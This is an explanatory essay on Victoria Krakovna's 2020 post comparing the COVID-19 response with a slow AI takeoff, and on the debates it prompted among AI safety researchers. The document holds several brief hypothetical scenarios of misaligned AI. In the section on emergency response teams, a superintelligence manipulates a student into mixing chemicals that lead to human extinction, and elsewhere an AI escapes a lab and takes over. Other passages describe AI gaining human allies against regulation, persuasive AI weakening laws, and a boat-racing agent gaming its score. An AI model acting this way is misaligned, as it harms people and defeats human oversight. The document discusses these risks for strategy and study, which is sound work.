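# Victoria Krakovna's lessons from COVID-19 for a slow AI takeoff

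## What did Krakovna argue?

An AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a modest influence on the world to transforming it. Researchers disagree about how quickly that would happen, and many have thought a slow takeoff safer than a fast one because it would give people time to see the danger and act. Victoria Krakovna questioned how much that time would help in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a post published on 31 May 2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. She was an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Her post compared the world's response to the virus with the way institutions might handle a gradual rise of advanced AI.

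Krakovna published the post on her personal blog and on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. The forum's moderators curated it, meaning they selected it for wider attention. Rohin Shah summarised it in issue 104 of the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Shah and other readers immediately disputed the comparison, and Krakovna later reviewed the post herself. She had labelled it "fairly speculative" from the start. When a reader asked how much the pandemic had changed her assessment of AI risk, she called it a minor update.

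### Slow and fast takeoff

Krakovna took her definition of slow takeoff from "Takeoff speeds", an essay that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in February 2018. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

An economy that doubles in T years grows by an average of 2^(1/T) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a doubling in four years and 100% for a doubling in one year. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, close to the 25 years that the blogger Scott Alexander gives for the present world economy in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. So in a slow takeoff, growth averages roughly six times its usual rate for four years before the most extreme phase begins. In a passage that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021),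 Christiano's essay describes a fast takeoff as growth going from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

"Slow" is therefore a relative term. Christiano would still call a takeoff slow if world economic output doubled in four years and doubled again in the fifth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). One LessWrong writer objected to Christiano's usage in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, arguing that people predictably take it to mean that advanced AI is a long way off. In fact, Christiano argued that AI has a large impact sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist.

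He thought this was more likely, though Alexander reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. Economic history offers some support. AI Impacts searched rough estimates of world output for periods in which output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled before in four times as many. It found one such period between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, less certain, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would have no parallel since 3000 BC.

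People who think a slow takeoff would be safer reason that weaker AI systems would come first. According to the part of Christiano's essay reproduced in Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, people will find it obvious that AI is about to transform the world well before it can destroy them, researchers will have time to try different approaches to safety, and policy-makers will have time to understand and respond. In a fast takeoff, Alexander says, researchers would have to prepare every necessary piece of alignment theory without trial and error, and load it into the first powerful system as soon as it existed.

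Christiano did not conclude that a slow takeoff would be easier to manage, and Krakovna presents her post as expanding on that point. In a fast takeoff, whoever builds the first general AI has a massive advantage and great freedom in how to use it, so a careful developer could perhaps ensure safety alone. If takeoff is slow, rivals have systems nearly as good and a developer that holds its system back for safety falls behind, so safety depends on many companies and governments acting together. Alexander describes such a world as having many opportunities to affect the outcome "but no real locus of control".

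### The argument in outline

Krakovna's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A slow takeoff gives society three advantages: the chance to learn from experience, to act on warning signs, and to reach a timely consensus that there is a serious problem.
2. The COVID-19 pandemic gave society the same three advantages.
3. Most of the world's institutions did not make use of them.
4. So, unless institutions improve, nobody should expect a slow takeoff to turn out well by default.

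The move from the third step to the fourth also assumes that how institutions responded to a virus is some guide to how they will respond to AI. Most of the later dispute concerns that assumption. The third step is a claim about most institutions, not all of them, and Krakovna notes that governments varied a lot in how well they acted.

### Learning from experience

In a slow takeoff, general AI (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) arrives in a world that less advanced systems have already changed a great deal. Those systems will have failed in various ways, and institutions will have had the chance to learn from the failures.

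Krakovna draws a parallel with SARS, the coronavirus disease that broke out in 2002 and 2003. She calls it a less "advanced" epidemic, one that did not spread across the world as COVID-19 did. She writes that health authorities learned useful lessons from SARS but did not manage to generalise them to a virus with somewhat different properties. The differences she names are asymptomatic transmission and "higher virulence". Asymptomatic transmission could make a lesson less useful, because finding and isolating visibly ill people works much less well when people who feel healthy also pass the infection on.

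Krakovna suggests that general AI may likewise differ from its predecessors in ways that make the old remedies hard to carry over. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter described this as a failure to generalise from "narrow" systems to general ones, and Krakovna objected to the word "narrow". She meant the increasingly general systems that developers are likely to build on the way to general AI, not the jump from, say, a chess program. This makes the worry more serious, because it applies even where each system looks much like the next. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the same uncertainty. It argues that the value of experimenting with early systems depends on whether the dangers of an AI far beyond human ability resemble those of one with, say, twice human ability. Its author still expects engineers who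 move in small steps to catch more problems than engineers who make one leap.

SARS is a slightly awkward example for Krakovna's purpose. Krakovna blames institutions in her conclusion, but part of the problem here is that a new hazard can differ from the last one. Authorities that had studied SARS diligently could still have prepared for the wrong disease. Better institutions would reduce this risk, though not eliminate it, by asking which of their lessons depended on features peculiar to the last case.

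### Warning signs

Krakovna argued that a slow takeoff would also provide advance evidence of danger, as the pandemic had. She said that experts had warned for many years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, but most governments did not stock up on medical supplies. Then, while the epidemic was spreading in China, Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand their testing capacity, and most did not do that either.

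Krakovna then argues that if governments neglected the cheap precautions she lists against a pandemic, a widely recognised risk with tangible consequences, they are less likely to prepare well for general AI, whose risks she considers less tangible and less well understood. The inference is natural, but it holds only so far as AI is the harder case overall. A longer period of warning, for instance, could make up for some of the vagueness of the threat.

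This is the strongest of her three comparisons because governments clearly failed to act: they knew roughly what to buy and did not buy it. Nobody needed new science to know that hospitals use a great many masks in an epidemic. The example gives less guidance on warnings about AI, where the appropriate response is often less obvious.

### Consensus and the missing fire alarm

People took a long time to broadly agree that COVID-19 was a serious problem, despite the experience of earlier epidemics and plenty of warning signs. Krakovna recalls that as late as March 2020, people were often dismissing the virus as "overblown" and "just like the flu". Responding in time meant acting before everyone agreed, and anyone who did so risked looking foolish. She calls it an "unfortunate irony" that those who played down the danger seemed like prudent sceptics, while those who wanted early precautions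 seemed to be panicking. She expects the same pattern with advanced AI.

Her reason draws on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay by Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked eight groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person looks to the others to see whether there is an emergency while trying to appear calm, so each sees only calm people.

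Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm breaks this deadlock without providing much evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, and smoke under a door is a better sign. An alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. The "no fire alarm" hypothesis is that general AI will have no such signal. Signs that it is near will always be open to argument, so no event before it arrives will make it generally acceptable to treat the danger as close. Yudkowsky adds that even inventors misjudge how near they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. At best, Yudkowsky argues, those who wait for a clear signal will not act "until it's too late to help much", a phrase from the essay quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

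Krakovna extends the hypothesis to slow takeoff, arguing that people might agree on the importance of general AI only when it arrives, too late to deal with the risks. Once a machine can do something, people tend to decide that it was never real AI, and she thinks this could go on indefinitely as more capable systems come into use. The hypothesis is a bolder claim for slow takeoff, because years of economic upheaval seem likely to settle the argument sooner. In a passage quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano wrote that "probably everyone is already freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerges.

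Yudkowsky is more forgiving of that habit of moving the goalposts. He argues that when a machine of 1974 did something impressive, the task could probably be done with a simple trick, so observers had grounds to discount the feat. If anything, this strengthens Krakovna's case, because goalposts are harder to pin down when people have respectable reasons for moving them than when they act in bad faith. Familiarity could have a similar effect, since every year without a catastrophe would look like evidence that none is coming. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* considers the possibility that AI will become like nuclear power, which everybody knows needs elaborate precautions, but finds it more plausible that gradual adoption will lead people to dismiss concern as alarmist.

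### Could the institutions improve in time?

Krakovna allowed that the upheaval that makes a slow takeoff dangerous might also produce better institutions, as those unable to keep up with the pace of change give way to more competent ones. In a reply to a reader, she mentioned that people might use powerful but not yet fully general AI to improve institutions, though she was unsure how well that would work.

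Krakovna worries that old institutions could fail before better ones form to replace them, leaving an increasingly chaotic world to deal with general AI. If output doubled in four years and then again in one, as in Christiano's figures, a new regulator or treaty organisation might have only about five years to form, win authority and learn to do its job. The Effective Altruism Forum post adds that if the world changes a great deal during takeoff, institutional reforms made beforehand may be irrelevant by the time they are needed.

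### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Two different claims come out of the post, and they need different amounts of support.

The weak conclusion is that a slow takeoff does not guarantee adequate action. The pandemic can support this without closely resembling a takeoff, because one good counterexample is enough to refute the idea that people who have time to respond to a danger will respond well. It only has to be a real case in which institutions had experience, warning and a chance to agree, and wasted them, and AI must not differ in a way that rules out the same failure. Krakovna's own wording, that we should not expect a good outcome by default, is a somewhat stronger claim, since it implies that such failures are usual. Many governments faced the same choice and most chose badly, which supports her claim, but they were also watching one another, like the students in the smoky room,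 so they are not fully independent cases.

Krakovna writes that if institutions are no more competent when general AI arrives, it is "not clear" that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. She does not claim that the two are equally dangerous. Her doubt is reasonable only if most of the benefit of a slow takeoff depends on the kind of institution that failed in 2020. Krakovna believes it does, because she thinks success requires institutional competence and large-scale coordination. But some of the benefit might not depend on such institutions. Engineers who test gradually stronger systems can find and fix faults even if no government notices a warning sign, and they would not have that chance in a fast takeoff.

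The comparison also depends on how bad a fast takeoff would be, and the pandemic provides no evidence on that. If a fast takeoff would almost certainly end in disaster, a slow one would be much safer even if institutions wasted most of the time they had. If a careful developer acting alone had a fair chance of getting a fast takeoff right, the advantage of a slow takeoff would be smaller, and the struggle among its many rivals could eliminate it. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* weighs these considerations and judges slow takeoff safer overall, but agrees with Krakovna that some benefits of a slow takeoff require considerable institutional competence, or luck.

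## Is a pandemic a fair comparison with slow takeoff?

Most readers who disputed *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* in 2020 agreed with Krakovna that governments had handled the virus badly, but disagreed about whether this was evidence about AI. Some thought a pandemic was too sudden, or too unlike alignment work, to be a useful guide. Others expected AI to be harder to manage than a virus and thought Krakovna was too hopeful.

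### Did the virus arrive too suddenly?

Matthew Barnett, a LessWrong contributor, thought the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly in early 2020, much as a powerful AI would in a fast takeoff after a long period in which AI hardly mattered. In a slow takeoff, AI systems worldwide become steadily more capable, and Barnett expected their effects to be as obvious as those of cars to anyone who goes outside. The effects of COVID-19 were less obvious. Researchers needed months of data analysis to establish that it was worse than seasonal flu, and it mainly killed old people, whose deaths Barnett thought society quietly discounts. AI would be doing a lot of important economic work well before the most dangerous period, so he doubted that people would keep dismissing it until general AI arrived.

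Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, replied that the world had seen plenty of warnings, including swine flu, bird flu and Ebola in the previous two decades and Bill Gates's public warnings. He thought the comparison with fast takeoff would work best in a world that had never seen this sort of pandemic. His reply shows that governments had time to prepare, but not that the danger grew gradually. Swine flu was not an early version of COVID-19 in the way a weaker AI system is an early version of a stronger one. Krakovna conceded that epidemics do not steadily become more severe, though she thought international travel was making them more frequent and more global. She saw AI's more gradual improvement as a reason for optimism.

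She also explained that she first compared the pandemic with a "medium" takeoff, on the scale of months, but decided while drafting that slow takeoff was a better match. In her reply to Barnett, she said that the response in 2020, once the virus was an apparent threat, is most relevant to a medium takeoff, while general readiness before 2020 is most relevant to a slow one.

This distinction answers much of Barnett's objection, but it also weakens some of Krakovna's evidence. Governments neglected their stockpiles before 2020, so that example still counts. But the month that Western countries wasted while the virus spread in China and the comparisons to flu in March are now evidence about a takeoff lasting months. Her claim about consensus is weakened most, because her examples of late agreement all come from 2020. As she says herself, pandemics were a widely recognised risk in the years before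 that. Governments more or less agreed on the danger and still did not buy the masks. If AI follows that pattern, the problem will be that agreement does not lead to action.

One of Krakovna's reasons for expecting late agreement about AI depends less on the pandemic. She accepted that people would notice the economic effects of advanced AI, but thought they might not realise that much more powerful systems were close behind, because people are generally bad at reacting to exponential trends. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she expected some people to take the risks of general AI more seriously and others to call the concerns overblown because their robot was not trying to take over the world. She thought the share of worried people would rise steadily, without a broad consensus until relatively late. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about public opinion, and the pandemic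 does little to support it. She told Barnett that she was "not very confident in this analogy overall".

Barnett made his case at greater length in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), which criticises the assumption of "an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI risk. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety and an open letter calling for a pause in building larger models, all while AI's economic effects were still tiny. He expected regulation to become stricter as AI improved, and gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception by the most powerful models. These events are good evidence that public concern can arise before general AI, but weaker evidence that governments will do enough. Barnett himself worried about hasty, badly designed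 rules.

### Are AI's problems easier to foresee?

Rohin Shah agreed that the response to COVID-19 could have been better. But in a comment, and more briefly in the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that alignment would involve fewer new problems than the pandemic did, that institutions would have more time to act, and that the aim in alignment is to prevent failures rather than contain them.

Shah said that COVID-19 brought problems nobody had recent experience with. He guessed that in earlier epidemics a country short of masks could buy them from unaffected countries, which no longer worked in 2020. Most of the United States had probably never had an extended shelter-in-place order, so officials had to work out what to include and how strict to be. Shah expected fewer such surprises in alignment. Misaligned AI does more damage as it becomes more powerful, but he thought the underlying causes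 of misalignment would not change much, so people could agree on them and look for solutions early.

Raemon, another LessWrong user, found it extremely surprising that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a virus. Shah explained that he was judging from a point about two years before it became too late to avert disaster, when people would already have experience with fairly strong systems. He agreed that powerful AI would affect society in more unfamiliar ways than COVID-19 had, but thought this mostly irrelevant to the narrower task of not building a superintelligent system that is trying to hurt people.

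Raemon then listed failures in the pandemic that had little to do with novelty:

- The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical tests in the United States, hampered efforts to expand testing.
- Hospitals did not start reusing protective equipment, even when it was clear that they would have to within a month.
- Governments waited three weeks before declaring lockdowns, when simple arithmetic showed that they needed to act promptly.
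- The media played down the risk and put the alarm down to racism.
- The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the World Health Organization made misleading statements.

This was one commenter's list from the middle of the pandemic, but it persuaded Shah. He edited his comment to say that institutions had failed at known problems too, so novelty does not really explain the failure. Krakovna added that the shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict, since experts expected a global respiratory pandemic. Another commenter noted that the median European country had more than ten times as many deaths per million people as the best performers, such as Taiwan, which faced the same new virus.

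So Shah's first objection does not excuse the institutions of 2020. Another commenter challenged his separate claim that the causes of misalignment will stay much the same by raising a problem that weak systems might never display. An AI could learn to value humans and then discover that the world is fundamentally made of atoms. It would then be unclear what its values refer to. Shah answered that humans have made the same discovery, so AI systems would presumably make it before they became as general as humans, and people would notice any trouble then. The commenter still thought we should expect doom by default if we can only solve problems after encountering them.

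Shah replied that this depends on what counts as encountering a problem. He gave the example of an AI trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which could end up circling to collect turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. A researcher could conclude only that a particular training method, with particular settings, fails on that level of the game. Shah agreed that people who learned so narrowly would be doomed. The researcher could instead conclude that AI systems sometimes fail to benefit humans, but solving a problem that broad would more or less mean solving alignment. Useful lessons lie somewhere in between, and it is hard to know in advance how general they should be. Health authorities had the same difficulty with SARS, so Shah's optimism here assumes that AI researchers will be better at generalizing from past problems, which is what Krakovna was worried about.

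### Would several years be enough?

Shah estimated that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He assumed that this was too slow for COVID-19 but thought it would be more than fast enough for alignment in a slow takeoff, where institutions would have several years to make the relevant decisions.

But the two months begin with the outbreak and leave out the years of warning before it. Governments acted once there was an emergency, and having years to prepare did not help much. Shah noted that AI probably would not produce a specific crisis that speeds up decisions, and that warning signs might lead to action that does not address the risk of extinction. A slow takeoff without a crisis would resemble the years before 2020, the period Krakovna considers most relevant. Barnett gives the main reason to hope for a better response, which is that AI would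 be changing people's lives throughout the takeoff, whereas most people could forget about pandemics between outbreaks.

### Prevention and containment

Governments in 2020 were trying to contain a virus that already existed, whereas alignment researchers hope to learn from failures in weaker AI systems and prevent anyone from deploying a powerful misaligned one. Shah said he would be "pretty pessimistic" if the plan were to notice failures in powerful systems and then quickly mobilise institutions. He therefore thought the right comparison was with what governments could have done before they knew about COVID-19, given the information they had then.

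Krakovna replied that people can prevent pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals that transmit viruses to humans and improving biosecurity to stop viruses escaping from laboratories. Shah agreed that these measures would make pandemics less likely, though he did not think current technology could eliminate them. He was unsure whether civilisation had been especially bad at prevention, given what people knew beforehand.

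Shah is right that the lockdowns of 2020 are poor evidence about prevention, but it is not obvious that preventing an AI disaster would be easier than preventing a pandemic. A government that spends money to prevent a pandemic has no visible result to justify the expense, and neither does a company that holds back an AI system that would have caused a disaster. AI may even be the harder problem in one respect. Raemon expected several companies to have similar technology shortly before the decisive period, with some as cautious as New Zealand or Singapore and others unable to bring themselves to slow down. New Zealand could protect its own people by closing its borders, but a cautious AI company has no similar way to protect itself from a careless rival.

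Shah still defended institutions up to a point. He argued that they work well enough to keep the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. These are upper limits based on one consideration, not his best estimate of the risk, and they still allow for a great deal of institutional failure.

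### Readers who expected worse

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime contributor to LessWrong, drew on the pandemic to predict that AI risk would become politicised and that dangerous AI would easily find human "allies" who would help prevent an effective response. He thought that making institutions more competent would therefore require large reforms of democratic politics. He doubted that these would be easy, because so many people already work on political dysfunction that they would have found any easy fixes by now. Dai said that he was "just pessimistic", whereas Krakovna had been pessimistic only if institutions did not improve.

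The allies he mentions are an important difference between AI and a virus. Plenty of people opposed the measures against COVID-19, but they had nothing to gain from the virus itself. An AI system can make money for its owners and be useful or even likeable to its users, which gives them reasons to defend it.

The pandemic had not changed Dai's or Krakovna's mind much. Dai was already pessimistic, and it mainly gave him a clearer picture of how coordination fails. Krakovna was only mildly surprised by the response, given what she already thought of institutions. Dai cited several prominent estimates that put the risk from AI between 1% and 10%, while another commenter put the chance of unaligned AI ending civilisation at around 75%. All these people had lived through the same pandemic, so their disagreement must come mostly from something else.

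Another reader argued that slow takeoff might be worse than fast takeoff. Even if the first powerful AI systems are aligned, a slow takeoff gives them a smaller head start over unaligned ones, and the work of keeping them aligned will probably put them at a further disadvantage. Institutions would have to prevent unaligned systems, or quickly shut them down, for long enough that the aligned ones could pull ahead. This would be harder than preparing for an emergency, because institutions would have to police every developer. But the argument applies only if the first powerful system is aligned, since a large head start for an unaligned system would be dangerous.

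### The late strong reaction

Shah also offered an argument he did not personally accept, in reply to people who predict failure at alignment from civilisation's other failures. The argument was that humanity had kept COVID-19 deaths to a fraction of what they could have been, so anyone who extrapolates directly from the pandemic should expect people to avert the worst effects of AI but still suffer some pretty bad ones.

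Sammy Martin developed a similar thought in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, published on 13 June 2020, two weeks after Krakovna's post. He cited her post as a good summary of the more obvious lessons and agreed that advance planning had been dismal. But he thought many pessimists, including himself, had underestimated how strongly governments and individuals would react once the danger was clear. He called this reaction the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a line in the Discworld novel *The Last Hero* that means "We who are about to die don't want to".

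Martin collected predictions that had turned out too gloomy. On 1 March, Dai had predicted 190–760 million deaths, with half the world infected; the forecasting company Good Judgment later gave only a 1% chance of more than 80 million deaths. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough, but compliance was higher than expected. Some of the error about deaths came from early data that greatly overstated how many infected people would need hospital treatment. That does not explain why forecasters were wrong about infections, or about which measures governments would take.

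The reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is a rough measure of this reaction. Martin put R at 3–4 before people changed their behaviour. European lockdowns lowered it to 0.6–0.8, and an epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. In countries without a coordinated response, such as the United States, R tended to stay near 1. Martin attributed this to people becoming more careful when cases rose and relaxing when cases fell.

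How much such a reaction helps depends on the disease. Suppose a lockdown cuts R by 80%, from 3.5 to 0.7. The table applies the same percentage cut to a less contagious disease and a more contagious one, and shows how many new infections there would be after five rounds of transmission, starting from 1,000 cases.

| R before lockdown | R during lockdown | New infections in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
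| 1.75 | 0.35 | about 5 |
| 3.5 | 0.7 | about 170 |
| 8 | 1.6 | about 10,500 |

An 80% cut in R stops a disease only if its R starts below 5. People might react more strongly to a worse disease, but there is a limit to how far they can avoid one another. Martin concluded that if R had started at 1.5–2, the same belated measures would have worked perfectly, even though governments had been "sleepwalking towards disaster" three weeks earlier. With an R of 8, the measures would clearly have been inadequate, so the outcome depended partly on luck.

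Martin imagined a slow takeoff going much the same way. Over a couple of years, some warning sign gets slightly worse every day. A group of safety researchers raises the alarm, but most people ignore them. Smaller disasters occur, as SARS and MERS did before COVID-19, and nobody learns from them. Governments and major news organisations announce that there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes suddenly change for no obvious reason, and governments impose bans and restrictions on AI development right before the crisis, or possibly too late. All three of Krakovna's failures occur in this story, but it could still end well.

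One reader worried that people reacted strongly to COVID-19 only because isolating themselves was also in their own interest. Staying at home protected them as well as others, and many did it before their governments told them to. This is a serious problem for Martin's AI scenario, because a company that stops developing powerful AI loses business and remains exposed to whatever its rivals build, and a person who refuses to use AI is no safer from a catastrophe. Without that self-interested caution, far more would depend on laws and international agreements. Martin also conceded that the reaction to AI might be weaker, because people remember disease and have strong instincts about contagion, but have nothing comparable for a danger that has never happened before.

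A later commenter doubted that emergency restrictions on AI would last even if governments adopted them. The commenter argued that by the time people panicked, developers might need only ten or a hundred times more computing power to reach superintelligence, and better algorithms could make up the difference during a ban. The commenter expected such policies to last several years at most, and expected highly persuasive AI systems to weaken any laws. A lockdown can reduce infections within weeks, but a ban on powerful AI would have to hold until researchers had solved alignment. Martin describes the late strong reaction as one that fades when people no longer feel an imminent threat.

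## How was the comparison used in later debates about AI strategy?

Jan Kulveit stopped working on AI alignment for a full year to help with the response to COVID-19. In 2022 he wrote a series of posts about the experience, one of which refers readers to Krakovna for what the pandemic has in common with some threats to humanity's survival. Kulveit thought that lessons from COVID-19 could transfer to another danger under four conditions:

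- The crisis unfolds over weeks or years, not seconds or hours.
- Governments have some role in it.
- The risk is at least partly visible.
- The general public is engaged.

A gradual takeoff in which governments struggle to understand events but can still regulate would meet all four conditions, unlike an AI that breaks out of a laboratory and takes over within hours. Krakovna had compared the pandemic only with slow takeoff, so she could accept most of this. But Kulveit treated COVID-19 as a crisis lasting months, which is closer to what Krakovna called a medium takeoff, and drew a different lesson from it.

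### Preparing for a short crisis

Krakovna was mainly concerned with what institutions do when they have plenty of notice, while Kulveit was more interested in what becomes possible once an emergency starts. During the pandemic, Western governments closed their borders, kept people at home for long periods and gave unconditional payments to much of the population, measures that had seemed politically impossible shortly before. Kulveit argued that people can use such opportunities if they already have a drafted policy, a team of experts and the right contacts. He thought people concerned with the long-term future were good at work that takes years, such as basic research, but much less prepared to act within days or weeks.

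Kulveit and technicalities (the forum name of Gavin Leech) turned this into a plan in *Case for emergency response teams* (2022). They drew on their experience helping to run Epidemic Forecasting, a research and policy group, during the pandemic. Its members advised legislators and international bodies, but it was often short of project managers. It was effective only because its core members already knew one another, and Kulveit and Leech thought it could have done much better if the team had trained together beforehand.

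ALERT, the Active Long-termist Emergency Response Team, was a proposed reserve force of 30 to 50 people, each more than 90% likely to be able to switch to emergency work at two days' notice. A dormant organisation would keep some money in the bank and its legal paperwork in order so it could hire people immediately. The reservists would practise together for one or two weeks a year, and someone would watch for dangers and call them up when one passed a clearly specified threshold.

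A threshold fixed in advance would partly make up for the lack of a fire alarm for AI, because a few dozen people can agree on when to act without waiting for everyone else. Case counts and death rates can set that threshold for a disease, but it is much harder to say what measurement should define an AI emergency, and the proposal does not include one. Its examples of suitable emergencies are COVID-19, a British project to review pandemic research quickly, and a massive geomagnetic storm.

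One reader objected that AI might never produce a visible crisis. In this reader's scenario, a researcher codes a good idea, and a performance number goes up on one computer cluster. The resulting superintelligence emails a student, who mixes a few chemicals without knowing what they are for, and everyone dies about a day after the first self-replicating nanotechnology appears. The reply was that many other paths are plausible, such as companies gradually handing their decisions to AI, or an AI built for hacking causing a major disaster that makes the world react. An emergency team would be useless in the reader's scenario, but so would almost any government, and Kulveit's conditions already exclude that scenario.

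### General incompetence or wariness of technology?

A team like ALERT can only advise, so its value depends on how governments behave under pressure. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo debated this in 2021, without citing Krakovna, in a long online conversation about how difficult alignment is. Ngo was more hopeful.

Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that any particular government, such as the American or British one, would prepare no better for general AI than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007. If governments did react, he expected them to do exactly the wrong thing in a specific way nobody could predict. His example was the Food and Drug Administration, which stopped hospitals from using their own COVID-19 tests because some might be inaccurate, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's tests were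 giving bad results.

Ngo suggested that a different lesson could be that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of serious harm. If so, they might restrict AI too. Yudkowsky called this "absurdly, absurdly optimistic" and said that Ngo was looking for a flattering description of a massive failure. He argued that governments that cautious would have agreed on an effective global ban on gain-of-function research, and they had not. Such research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

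Ngo said that this was not his main prediction, but that Yudkowsky had picked only the pessimistic interpretations. He asked what could have led anyone to forecast such severe lockdowns in so many countries. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not forecast them and had expected the virus to "rip through everything". Sammy Martin had found the same mistake among other pessimists when he described the late strong reaction.

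Ngo later told a reader that he saw powerful forces opposing technological progress in general, which had held back nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering. He did not expect these forces to single out the most dangerous technologies. If they were even roughly rational, he wrote, gain-of-function research would be one of their main targets.

This makes his suggestion more believable but less comforting. Regulators who are wary of anything new could keep AI out of hospitals and courts for years while labs went on building stronger systems. People would then see less of AI in daily life, which would undercut Matthew Barnett's main reason for hope. Yudkowsky expected something like this, with bureaucracy keeping AI from having much effect on economic output before it became powerful enough to kill everyone.

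Much of Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about governments came from their different views of takeoff. Ngo asked whether the limits Yudkowsky saw on cooperation would still apply in a world that had gone through a century of change in a decade and become ten times richer, but Yudkowsky did not expect such a world to exist.

### Gain-of-function research as a practice run

A year later, Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, built his own argument around gain-of-function research. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), posted under the name So8res, he criticised the hope that governments will start acting sensibly after a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger of the same kind.

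Soares had advised members of the effective altruism movement in early 2021 to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. He considered biological risks a much easier problem. Public money pays for much of the risky research, and he thought it had little support beyond a handful of scientists who found it interesting. The pandemic had also just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous financial reasons to rush ahead, and the argument that they might cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022 he thought campaigners on biological risks had achieved "approximately nothing", and he concluded that governments would not manage the harder problem of AI either.

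Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, challenged this inference most directly. He argued that a government can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, because governments are large and inconsistent, and that COVID-19 is only one example. He still put the chance that governments would act sanely on AI at only about 10%. Other readers suggested cases where governments had done better, such as preparations for the Y2K computer bug, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons.

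These cases show that governments can act before a disaster, but nobody was making large profits from the Y2K bug or from asteroids. Kaj Sotala cited the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons turned out not to be very useful in modern war, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The slow spread of nuclear weapons is a better counterexample, since many states had strong reasons to want them. Another commenter answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could put pressure on smaller states. The same could happen with AI only if the leading powers themselves wanted to restrict it.

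Some readers doubted that the pandemic had been a proper test, because governments mostly believed that the virus came from animals and so did not see it as a warning about laboratories. Krakovna, reviewing her own post, had counted it as a warning sign about gain-of-function research only because a laboratory origin was a real possibility. Rob Bensinger replied that governments had also neglected investment in vaccines, which help against natural viruses too. He thought that an early AI accident would resemble the eventual danger even less than a possible laboratory leak resembles a confirmed one. Oliver Habryka expected people to explain such an accident away by blaming, for example, the company's chief executive.

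It is also unclear how hard anyone had tried. One reader knew of no effective altruist projects aimed at gain-of-function research, and others asked what the "valiant effort" that Soares mentioned had consisted of. A participant in British policy work during the pandemic had the opposite impression, that influencing policy was easy and neglected. A commenter pointed out that Congress had dropped about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's Build Back Better plan. The record up to 2022 was poor, but this partly reflected a small movement's inexperience in politics.

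Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, said that government action had never been their main hope. They expected a warning shot to convince AI companies that the risk was real and lead them to do more alignment work. This view avoids Soares's argument about governments, but it depends on companies giving up an advantage over their rivals.

Two readers estimated the chance that a warning shot would occur and help avert disaster. Eli Lifland gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they could get it carried out, and a 5% chance that it would then turn disaster into success. These multiply to about 0.7%. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot much less likely, at under 10%, but gave an 80% chance that it would shift effort from building stronger AI to aligning it and a 70% chance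 that this would be enough. His figures multiply to at most 5.6%. Both sets of figures were quick guesses. Larsen agreed with Soares about governments, but his estimate was higher because he expected AI researchers to respond well.
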